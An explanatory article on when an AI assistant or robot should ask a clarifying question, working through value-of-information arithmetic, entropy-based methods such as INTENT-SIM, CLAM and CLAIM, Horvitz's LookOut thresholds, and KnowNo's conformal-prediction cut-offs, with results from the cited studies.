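# Estimating uncertainty about user intent to decide when a clarifying question pays off

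## The choice between asking and acting

People often give AI assistants ambiguous requests. The assistant can act on its best guess or ask the user a clarifying question to narrow down what the request means. A wrong guess wastes work and sometimes does damage. A needless question takes up the user's time, and an assistant that checks every detail saves them little effort. Decision theory, the study of making choices under uncertainty, has had a rule for this kind of choice since the 1960s, which is to get more information if the improvement it brings to the outcome, on average, outweighs the time and effort of getting it.

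In its published guidelines for its models' behavior, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that misreads the request "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI advises considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". It doesn't specify when a question is appropriate, which the arithmetic can help determine.

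Suppose the user who made the desktop request may want the files sorted into folders, or may want them deleted, perhaps because the computer is about to go to a colleague. The assistant cannot observe what the user wants, called the intent, so it assigns a probability to each possibility, say 0.8 to sorting and 0.2 to deleting. These probabilities are its belief. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. At first, let the right action have a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. A score of 0 is much too high for deleting files the user wanted, so it will change below. The cost of asking, written c, is the user's time, effort and annoyance on the same scale. If c is 0.05, avoiding the question is worth a twentieth as much to the user as getting the right action.

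Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a belief is. It is the sum of each probability p times the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, so it doesn't take utilities into account. For the desktop belief, that gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. Entropy is zero when one intent has all the probability, 1 bit when two intents are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are.

### What the user can settle

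An assistant may be unsure what the user means, or it may lack the knowledge to answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with the question "Who won the championship in 2024?", which could be about any sport. A precise question about an obscure fact has only one meaning, but a model may still not know the answer. Ambiguity is a reason to ask the user or hold off, while missing knowledge is a reason to hedge, use a tool or improve the model. On the desktop, only the user can say whether the files should stay. But an assistant that can't tell whether an oddly named file belongs to a running program should look it up, since the user probably doesn't know either.

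A single confidence score doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the next action from uncertainty about the request. In an example from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), a shopping agent asked to "find me a shirt" may report low confidence because dozens of similar shirts are available, which calls for care, or because the user never mentioned a size or color, which calls for a question. Matsnev therefore prompts the model to rate its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request separately, and has the agent ask when the request uncertainty reaches a fixed threshold. In a simulated household where half the tasks lacked needed details, this raised the F1 score for asking, which penalizes both missed and needless questions, by 73% over a single-score method, averaged across five models. F1 reflects whether the agent asked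 on the incomplete tasks, but doesn't account for the burden each question places on the user.

More capable models will not eliminate ambiguity. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that it cannot be "trained away", because the user has not supplied the information. Even a model that could answer every question would have to find out which one the user was asking. A better model may guess the user's intent more accurately, for instance from a traveler's past bookings, but this only reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

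Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if more information cannot reduce it and epistemic if more information can. Nahum and colleagues class ambiguity as aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that these labels fit awkwardly once an assistant can talk to its user, because one follow-up question may remove ambiguity that is irreducible given only the conversation so far. According to the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), neither notion is absolute, and changing the context can turn one into the other. For deciding whether to ask, it is simpler to consider who has the missing information, which sometimes even the user lacks.

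The two kinds of uncertainty also overlap, because a model can miss an ambiguity when it lacks the relevant knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films has no second interpretation to ask about. On a set of ambiguous trivia questions, larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all. Low entropy may therefore mean that the request is clear or that the model does not know the alternatives.

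### What an answer is worth

The value of a question is the expected utility of acting after the answer, minus the expected utility of acting now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to language-model agents. In symbols, for a question q with possible answers y and possible actions a:

VOI(q) = Σ p(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

The sum runs over the answers, and p(y) is the probability of getting answer y. EU(a | y) is the expected utility of action a after the assistant updates its belief on that answer, and EU(a) is the action's expected utility under the current belief. Each "max" picks the best available action. The assistant should ask q when VOI(q) is greater than c.

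On the desktop, sorting the files now has an expected utility of 0.8, and deleting them has 0.2. If the assistant asks first and the answer always reveals the true intent, it can choose the right action every time and get a utility of 1. Asking therefore adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 over the best it can do without asking. All of this gain comes from the one case in five where the reply changes the assistant's action from sorting to deleting.

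That 0.20 is also the most any question can be worth, because no answer is more useful than learning the intent outright, which decision theorists call perfect information. If interrupting this user loses 0.25, the assistant can rule out asking, however the question is worded. Before the loss from interrupting is subtracted, an answer is never worth less than zero on average, since an assistant that updates correctly can always act as it would have without the answer.

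Real answers are less reliable, because people skim questions and assistants word them badly. Suppose the reply matches the user's true intent only 90% of the time, and the assistant does what the reply says. The reply is "sort" with probability 0.74 (0.72 from users who want sorting and 0.02 from users who do not) and "delete" with probability 0.26 (0.18 from users who want deletion and 0.08 from users who do not). The assistant is then right with probability 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90, so the question is worth 0.10, half as much as one that is always answered correctly.

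At 80% reliability, the question no longer has any value. After a reply of "delete" the two intents are equally likely, so the assistant may as well sort the files as planned. The answer still lowers the entropy by 0.18 bits on average, but it never gives the assistant a reason to act differently. Two such questions can be worth asking even when one is not. If the errors are independent, two replies of "delete" make deletion four times as likely as sorting, and the pair of questions is worth about 0.10. An assistant that evaluates one question at a time would therefore stop too early.

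The stakes matter more than any of this. Suppose a wrong action now has a utility of −5 and doing nothing has a utility of 0. Sorting the files has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so without asking, the assistant does best by leaving them alone, for a utility of 0. With a perfect answer it earns 1. The question is therefore worth 1.0, five times as much as before, even though the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is still 0.72 bits. Even an answer that is right 90% of the time is now worth 0.62, because the assistant sorts the files if the answer is "sort" and does nothing if it is "delete", when it is still too unsure to act.

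Entropy can also mislead by being high when a question is worth nothing. The assistant might be certain that the user wants the files sorted but think of four equally likely reasons: a presentation, a lost document, a visiting colleague, or irritation with the mess. If intent includes the reason, the belief carries 2 bits, almost three times as much as before. But all four reasons call for the same folders, so asking about them is worth nothing. Nahum and colleagues give the real example of "What is the tallest building in the world?", which can refer to the highest occupied floor or to the tip, though both readings may lead to the same building. They add that the difference may matter later in the conversation. If a follow-up is likely, the utilities should include its consequences, and asking may then be worthwhile.

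The main objection to deciding by entropy alone is that it ignores the reward from the task and the differing costs of questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to expected information gain, the average fall in entropy that an answer brings.

Both measures fit the definition of uncertainty in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), which is the expected loss from the best action under one's present beliefs. If the action is to assign a probability to every possibility, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, this definition yields entropy. If the loss for the desktop is instead how far the payoff falls short of the right action's payoff, the uncertainty is 0.20 with the mild payoffs, 1.0 with the severe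 ones and 0 for the four reasons. These values equal what a perfect answer was worth in each case. Entropy is therefore a sound measure of uncertainty for a forecaster, but an assistant moving someone's files has a different loss and needs a measure based on it.

These sums are easy to compute, but their inputs are hard to estimate, and the belief is probably the most delicate of them. If the assistant puts 0.98 on sorting where 0.8 would be justified, it values a perfect answer at only 0.12 instead of 1.0, even with the severe payoffs, and a moderate penalty for asking is enough to make it act without asking. Matsnev notes that language-model agents tend to be overconfident, so errors in this direction are to be expected.

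### From sampling to an email assistant

The rule predates any software that could use it. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for the economics of sampling. A manufacturer deciding how many items to test before accepting a batch faces a version of the desktop problem, since each test costs money and may not change the decision. Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) defines the value of a piece of information as the most a decision-maker would pay to have it before choosing. In the limiting case, a clairvoyant reveals the uncertain fact with certainty. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both trace their methods to these two works.

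Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same reasoning to a computer's questions to its user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside the Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. Its initial training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, and if the user didn't reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

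Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants, which makes six numbers. He gives no default values, so these are only an illustration:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.5p + 1.0(1 − p), or 1 − 0.5p. Acting has an expected utility of 1.0p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.6p. Asking has an expected utility of 0.9 for any p. The best option at a given p is the one with the highest expected utility. Doing nothing and asking are equally good where 1 − 0.5p = 0.9, at p = 0.20. Asking and acting are equally good where 0.4 + 0.6p = 0.9, at p ≈ 0.83. So LookOut should do nothing below 0.20, ask between 0.20 and 0.83, and act above 0.83.

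The same steps work for any six utilities. Write N for doing nothing, D for dialog and A for acting, with G when the user has the goal and ¬G when the user does not:

Lower threshold = [u(N,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / ([u(N,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(N,G)])

Upper threshold = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)])

The lower threshold depends on how the harm of a needless question compares with the benefit of a welcome one. The upper threshold depends on how the extra harm of an unwanted action compares with the small benefit of acting without asking first. When unwanted actions do a lot of harm, the upper threshold moves toward 1 and the program asks more often.

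The formula for the value of information gives the same result. In the table, asking always earns 0.1 less than the best option in its column, so it is equivalent to getting a perfect answer with a penalty of 0.1. At p = 0.8, acting at once earns 0.88 and a perfect answer would raise that to 1.0, so the question is worth 0.12 and LookOut should ask. At p = 0.9, the question is worth only 0.06 and LookOut should act. The thresholds are where the value of the question equals the penalty. As the penalty rises, they move toward each other. They meet at p = 0.55 when the penalty reaches 0.27, and above that penalty asking is never best.

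Horvitz expected the utilities to vary with context. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in other work, and if its utility drops from 0.4 to 0, the upper threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.90. The window is less of a nuisance on a large screen. Inaction does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for intervening. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz notes that choosing a threshold implicitly assumes some set of utilities. A threshold rule, which triggers a question whenever a score passes a fixed level, can therefore be rational as long as the stakes stay the same. When they change, somebody has to reset the threshold, and Dong and colleagues criticize confidence thresholds for needing this kind of tuning from task to task.

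LookOut also had an option that the table leaves out. When it could not work out which day a message referred to, it could show the whole week and let the user choose. This follows Horvitz's principle of doing less, but doing it correctly, when uncertainty is high. The desktop assistant could likewise move everything into one archive folder. A cautious, reversible action like this often removes most of the benefit of asking. If archiving is worth 0.7 under either intent, then with the severe payoffs a perfect answer is worth 0.3 instead of 1.0.

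LookOut needed only two thresholds because it dealt with a single yes-or-no goal, so one probability could represent its uncertainty. An open-ended request comes without a list of possible intents, a table of utilities or a fixed set of replies, so an assistant has to estimate all three before it can compare asking with acting. *LHAW* (February 2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, found that agents still had no robust way to ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption.

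## INTENT-SIM: measuring disagreement among simulated answers

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) have a language model play the user to get a list of possible intents. Their method, INTENT-SIM, first posted in 2023, scores each request by the entropy of the replies a user might give to a clarifying question. A higher score means a stronger case for asking.

In one example, a user wants the sentence "There, on the trunk" translated into French. The model first writes a clarifying question, "What type of trunk are you referring to?" It then answers that question ten times in the role of the user, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Some answers will mean the same thing in different words, so the answers are compared in pairs by a smaller model that detects when one sentence follows from another. Two answers go into the same group if either follows from the other.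 Each group counts as one intent, and its share of the ten answers is its estimated probability.

Suppose six of the ten answers describe the back of a car and four describe a storage chest, which matches the 60/40 split in the paper. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or 0.97 bits. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the clarifying question is whether the user means awards won or nominations, and 80% of the simulated answers choose awards won. An eight-to-two split has an entropy of 0.72 bits. An assistant that could ask only one question would ask about the trunk, because its entropy is higher.

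The score is a rough estimate. An intent with a 10% chance of coming up in each answer is missing from all ten about 35% of the time. Zhang and Choi also sample at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between possible next words. If two intents differ by a single word and the model gives them odds of 4 to 1, sampling produces them at 16 to 1, and all ten answers agree more than half the time. The grouping can also fail, because a vague answer such as "Something to store things in" follows from both the car and the chest. One such answer could merge the two groups and reduce the entropy to zero.

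### When a question fixes the answer

Zhang and Choi don't judge such a score by whether it detects ambiguous requests, because many ambiguous requests don't need a clarifying question. For example, "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does. For other ambiguous requests, the model doesn't know the answer under any reading, so the user's reply wouldn't help it answer.

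A clarifying question helps when the model's direct answer is wrong and the user's reply would lead it to the right one. In the paper's example, a user who means the women's singles asks who won the US Open, and the assistant answers Novak Djokovic. If it had asked which event the user meant, it would have answered Coco Gauff. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the average improvement from asking, over many such requests, measures the value of information that the previous section calculated.

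The paper uses two tests. In the budget test, the assistant may ask about only b% of the requests. It asks about those with the highest scores and answers the rest directly, and the test measures its accuracy on the whole set. Choosing requests at random would capture b% of the gain from asking about all of them, so a score is useful only if choosing by it captures more.

The other test is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen request that clarification would improve gets a higher score than a randomly chosen request that it wouldn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC covers every possible cut-off, so the test doesn't require choosing one.

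Both tests need requests whose true intent is recorded. For question answering, Zhang and Choi used 652 ambiguous and 830 clear questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built on real Google searches. For natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they used 504 ambiguous pairs. For translation, they used 88 ambiguous English sentences, each with two French translations, and 176 clear ones.

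In these tests, an oracle wrote the clarifying questions and replies. The oracle was GPT-3.5, which received all the interpretations of a request and wrote a question to distinguish them, along with the reply for each one. INTENT-SIM used the tested model's own question only to compute the entropy. This keeps badly worded questions from affecting the comparison, but a deployed assistant has no oracle, and its own questions would probably help less.

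### The results, and a case where asking did harm

Clarifying every request usually helped. In question answering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points for all three models, for example from 51.8% to 61.8% for GPT-3. In inference, it rose by 4 to 12 points. The translation test checked whether a model gave the intended translation a higher probability than the other one, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 rose from 50.0% to 85.8%, but the two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fell from 50.0% to 43.2% and 40.9%.

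In theory this shouldn't happen, since the answer itself can't hurt an assistant that updates on it correctly, but Llama 2 evidently didn't update correctly. Zhang and Choi blame its weak translation ability and too little multilingual training. Asking doesn't help when the model can't use the answer, and the entropy of the simulated replies doesn't show when that is the case, because a sentence can have two clear meanings that the model can't translate.

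The main comparison covers six combinations of task and model, leaving out Llama 2 on translation. It tests INTENT-SIM against three other methods. "Likelihood" uses the probability the model gives to its direct answer and triggers a clarifying question when this is low. "Self-Ask" prompts the model to state whether a follow-up question is needed and uses the probability of "No". "Sample entropy" computes the entropy of several sampled direct answers, without simulating a user.

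| Task | Model | INTENT-SIM AUROC | Best competitor's AUROC | INTENT-SIM's share of the possible gain at b = 10%, 20%, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | GPT-3 | 0.512 | 0.547 (likelihood) | 13%, 21%, 24% |
| Inference | Llama 2 7B | 0.531 | 0.477 (Self-Ask) | 24%, 24%, 15% |
| Inference | Llama 2 13B | 0.544 | 0.526 (likelihood) | 14%, 23%, 32% |
| Question answering | GPT-3 | 0.628 | 0.625 (sample entropy) | 17%, 29%, 49% |
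| Question answering | Llama 2 7B | 0.501 | 0.532 (sample entropy) | 6%, 19%, 26% |
| Question answering | Llama 2 13B | 0.570 | 0.552 (sample entropy) | 11%, 17%, 37% |

INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of the six settings, and its lead was statistically significant in three of them. But its scores ranged from 0.501 to 0.628, not far above guessing. Its best result, with GPT-3 on question answering, beat sample entropy by 0.003, and the two methods did equally well at every budget. With Llama 2 7B on inference, the share of the gain fell from 24% to 15% as the budget grew from 20% to 30%, so the extra questions spoiled more answers than they fixed. According to the 2023 abstract of *Clarify When Necessary*, INTENT-SIM doubled the gain from random selection at a 10% budget. The table shows this in only one setting, and the 2025 abstract omits the claim.

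The idea seems sound, but the evidence that it works well is thin and comes from GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are far behind current models. Newer models still differ in how much they gain from a clarified request. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six models AmbigQA questions, first as written and then reworded to fit one specific intent. The rewording raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B improved only from 33.1% to 33.7% because it often lacked the facts. Baan and colleagues therefore let the assistant decline to answer as a third option, though they found it hard to tell when it should decline rather than ask.

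Entropy is still a weak predictor with newer models. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed a partner's instructions to place pieces and stated their beliefs about which piece the partner meant. The entropy of those beliefs predicted the models' own wrong placements with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. This target is easier than INTENT-SIM's, which also requires that a clarifying question would have fixed the mistake.

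Before asking a clarifying question, an assistant could check whether it can use the reply. In Tang and colleagues' procedure, the model proposes several answers to a request, writes a clarified version of the request for each one, and then answers each version repeatedly. An answer counts as available only if the model reliably returns to it. If only one answer meets this test, a reply from the user is unlikely to lead the model to a different one. The test measures consistency, so a model that is reliably wrong will pass.

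### CLAM: classifying the request first

Before INTENT-SIM, *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) used a simpler method, in which the model classifies the request as ambiguous or not. The prompt shows a few labeled questions followed by the new one, and the score is the probability the model gives to the label "True", meaning ambiguous. If the score is high, the model asks a clarifying question, gets a reply and then answers. Otherwise, it answers directly.

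To test this, Kuhn and colleagues took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous copy of each. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They gave a second language model the original question and had it answer clarifying questions as the user would. In a manual check, 98.8% of its replies on this dataset were correct. On another dataset, where one name could refer to two different things, only 67.7% were correct, because some replies fitted both.

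The scoring penalized needless questions by multiplying the score for an answer by 0.8 if the assistant had asked about a question that was already clear. The default model, which almost never asked, scored 34.25. Always asking scored 48.25, and CLAM scored 54.40. Kuhn and colleagues call the 0.8 arbitrary and show that CLAM leads at every value they tried. But the size of its lead over always asking depends almost entirely on the multiplier. The lead is 13.5 points if a needless question halves the score, 6.2 points at 0.8, and 1.3 points with no penalty.

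CLAM's trivia questions also make it unusually easy to decide whether to ask for clarification. Nobody can guess who "she" is, so an ambiguous question in this dataset is nearly always worth asking about. But "She's from Boston" is ambiguous because there is more than one Boston, and a good ambiguity classifier would trigger a pointless question about it. INTENT-SIM can in principle avoid this, because the entropy is low if nine of ten simulated users mean Boston, Massachusetts.

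### CLAIM: disagreement between models

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) computes entropy over answers instead of intents. Five different models each answer the request directly, and the method groups answers with similar meanings. The cut-off for asking is an entropy of 0.45, measured with natural logarithms. The lowest entropy possible without full agreement is 0.50, when four models agree and one differs, so the method flags a request whenever at least one model disagrees.

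They use several models because one model may interpret a request the same way every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also found that a model can pick an arbitrary interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer consistently, so its uncertainty looks low. On IN3, a benchmark of vague instructions, 88% of the requests are labeled as needing clarification. Repeated samples from one model flagged 34% of them, and the five models flagged 73%. On CLAMBER, a broader benchmark where half the requests need clarification, one model flagged 31% and the five flagged 61%.

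Different models also know different things, so they can disagree about a clear question. Nahum and colleagues argue more generally against measuring ambiguity through answers, because a model's ignorance can inflate the disagreement, or hide it when the model gives the same guess under every interpretation. They compute entropy over the interpretations alone, as INTENT-SIM does with simulated replies. Across three benchmarks, this detected ambiguity slightly better than the answer-based methods, with an AUROC of 0.633 against 0.609, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. However, they tested how well the method detects ambiguity, and a model's ignorance does matter when the aim is to find clarifying questions worth asking.

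Yang and colleagues also supplement entropy with another model's judgment of whether the request lacks critical information. When this judgment conflicts with the entropy rule, a further model decides. The two conflicted on 52% of the training requests, so they measure different things. For each request that needs clarification, the system generates three questions with simulated replies and keeps the question that most reduces disagreement among the five models.

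This procedure can take up to 25 model calls per request, which would be too slow in conversation. Yang and colleagues use it only to build about 10,000 training examples, which teach a single 8-billion-parameter model to decide in one call whether to ask. Training raised the model's accuracy from 54.9% to 65.2% on CLAMBER and from 78.7% to 87.0% on IN3. When the training labels came from the entropy rule alone, accuracy on CLAMBER was 48.6%, no better than random guessing. On IN3, even the trained model scored slightly below an assistant that asked about every request, which would have scored 88.0%.

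### Agents that report their own uncertainty

Sampling ten answers is practical for one request, but an agent that takes dozens of steps would have to repeat the sampling at each step. The separate ratings that Matsnev asks for need no extra samples. For uncertainty about the request, the prompt defines three points on the scale: 0 means the request specifies everything, 0.5 means it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent has to ask if the rating is 0.5 or higher.

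Matsnev ran five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, on 100 tasks in each environment. In the simulated household, F1 rose from 0.39 for single-score agents to 0.68, a 73% gain. In a simulated web shop, it rose from 0.18 to 0.46. These gains are large, but the baseline was weak. If half the tasks lack details, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67, so accuracy is more informative because it also counts correct decisions not to ask. Accuracy averaged 68% in the household and 49% in the shop, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

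The extra reporting also lowered the average task completion rate across all models and environments, from 28.6% for agents reporting a single score to 27.0%. In some of the failures, much of the agent's reasoning was about whether the request was complete, and little was about what to do next.

### Where to put the cut-off

INTENT-SIM, CLAM's classifier and Matsnev's self-reports all produce a score that ranks requests. Each still needs a threshold for when the assistant should ask, and a threshold that suits one model can be useless for another. In Matsnev's household experiment, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.74 to 0.07, because the model almost stopped asking, but raised DeepSeek's from 0.71 to 0.88.

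Zhang and Choi deliberately leave the budget open because the right number of clarifying questions depends on the domain and the user. They note that a high-stakes setting may call for frequent questions and an urgent one for few. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the questions helped. The budget test included clear inputs as well as ambiguous ones, and with GPT-3 on question answering, clarifying every input would have gained about 4.7 points. Clarifying only the top 30% captured 49% of that gain, or about 2.3 more right answers for every 30 clarifying questions.

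At that rate, users must answer about 13 questions for each additional right answer. That is too many for trivia, where a user who gets the wrong US Open champion can ask again, but it may be well worthwhile if a wrong answer means a deleted folder. Entropy doesn't measure these stakes, so to set the cut-off, the assistant's designers must measure how often a question at each level of entropy fixes the answer, and put a value on the mistake and on the user's time.

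## KnowNo: a robot that asks when more than one plan remains plausible

KnowNo, a method for robots that follow instructions in plain language, lets the user pick an acceptable error rate, then uses a set of solved examples to set the cut-off. A cut-off chosen by hand doesn't tell the user how often the assistant will do the wrong thing. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, which could start a fire.

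A language model first writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels the options A to E. The model then answers with a single letter, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter as the probability of that option. It scores letters because a whole sentence becomes less probable with every extra word. On instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time when Ren and colleagues scored sentences, compared with 79% of the time when they scored letters.

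### How solved examples set the cut-off

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. It works even if the scores are poor. It requires only a set of cases with known right answers, called a calibration set, and new cases from the same source.

Each calibration case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model did badly. With n cases and an acceptable error rate of ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

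k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

Call that score q. For a new request, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 15%, k is 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the 85th smallest score is 0.70, the cut-off is 0.30, because the model gave the right option a probability of at least 0.30 in 85 of the 99 cases. Suppose a new request has four options, with probabilities of 0.55 for the plastic bowl, 0.33 for the metal bowl, and 0.08 and 0.04 for two others. Only the two bowls are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the user means. If the probabilities were 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first option would be above it and the robot would act.

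The guarantee follows from counting. Imagine adding the new request's score, which nobody knows yet, to the other 99. If the request comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the right option has a probability of at least 0.30 and stays in the set. In general:

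P(the right option is in the kept set) ≥ 1 − ε

The robot carries out the right option if it is the only one left, and asks the user to choose if others remain too. Assuming the user answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step, it fails only when the right option has been eliminated, which happens at most 15% of the time.

The guarantee doesn't limit the number of questions. Even if the model's probabilities were useless, KnowNo would still meet the target, because the cut-off would fall until the robot asked about nearly everything. Ren and colleagues show that KnowNo keeps as few options as possible on average if the probabilities are accurate, but fewer options don't always mean fewer questions. If two requests have four options in total, the robot asks twice when each has two, but once when one has a single option and the other has three. Ren and colleagues leave reducing the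 number of questions to future work.

A very good model can cause a different problem by raising the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.60 and the model splits its probability evenly between two bowls, neither bowl reaches it and no options remain. KnowNo still asks for help, since it acts only when exactly one option remains, but it has no choices to offer.

### Simulated and real robots

In simulation, Google's language model PaLM 2 planned for a robot arm that moved blocks and bowls around a table. Ren and colleagues made the instructions vague about objects ("receptacle" for a bowl), numbers or positions ("next to the green bowl"), and ran each method 200 times on each kind of vagueness. KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85% success. It asked for help in 18% of the trials with vague objects, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

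KnowNo's main baseline, Simple Set, treats the model's probabilities as accurate. It adds options from the most to the least likely until they total more than 85%. If the probabilities were 80%, 10%, 6% and 4%, it would keep two options and ask, while KnowNo would act. Simple Set didn't reach the target success rate consistently, and at some success rates KnowNo needed up to 24% less help. Another baseline, which prompted the model 20 times with different examples, did well at lower success rates but took 20 times as much computation. A simpler baseline had the model state whether it was certain, which gave the user no way to choose a success rate.

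Ren and colleagues ran two main tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, only some of which it had been given. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them away or threw them out. They tuned Simple Set to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo, so that they could compare how much human help each method required.

| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
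|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, 75% | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting, 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Kitchen, 85% | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Kitchen, 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo's plans met both targets. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because its movements worked about 86% of the time, and the guarantee doesn't cover movements. Asking raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%. This took 67 questions per 100 requests, or about 2.7 for each extra correct plan, far fewer than the 13 or so per extra correct answer in INTENT-SIM's trivia test. But many of the kitchen requests were ambiguous by design, and the experiments assumed that people always answered correctly. The food-sorting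 robot asked at least one question in 92% of its 50 trials.

Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as the kitchen planner. It favored options D and E over A and B, so its probabilities were worse. The robot's plans were still right 87% of the time, but it asked a question on 86% of requests instead of 67%.

Better probabilities should therefore mean fewer questions, and several follow-up papers try to improve them. *LBAP* (2024) also estimates whether each step is feasible. *Introspective Planning* gives the model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model to produce smaller sets and reports fewer requests for help than its baselines.

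### Right on average

The 85% target is an average over all requests. Suppose 80% of requests are clear, and the robot always keeps the right option for those. It can then meet its target while keeping the right option for only 25% of the ambiguous requests, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85.

In the kitchen, a user said "Put the soda in the drawer" without saying which drawer. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option, acted without asking, and happened to be right. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias toward top drawers. Anyone who wanted the middle drawer would keep getting the wrong one, yet the robot could still meet its target success rate.

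The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a bad cut-off. With 99 cases, about one set in a hundred would leave the true success rate below 76%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a stricter cut-off so that the promised rate holds for 99% of calibration sets. To promise an error rate of at most 15%, they have to calibrate for about 11%.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) try to prevent lucky guesses. KnowNo's calibration requires only one acceptable option to stay in the set, while theirs requires all of them, so if a request fits two drawers, both should stay. They also have the model list the user's possible intents before it rates the options. If the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the model has to consider that the user may be left-handed, even if every movement the robot has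 planned goes to the right.

Their robot also checks whether it can do what the user wants. It predicts the results of ten sampled movements, and the list of options includes "none of the above". If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over. In ambiguous tasks, calibrated questions raised the success rate by 15% over a similar system without calibration, though with 20 trials per task that is about three more successes per task.

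### Several steps and changing conditions

If a task has three independent steps and the robot gets each one right 85% of the time, it gets all three right only 61% of the time. In real tasks the steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration case, as they did with the food-sorting robot. The task's score comes from the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. A cut-off low enough for that step is low enough for the others, so the guarantee covers the entire task. But the lower cut-off also lets more wrong options through, so the robot asks more questions.

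*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a chatbot that can ask several questions in a row. A language model rates how ambiguous the request still is, and calibration determines when the chatbot may stop asking and answer. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the request is unambiguous by then, but not that the answer is correct.

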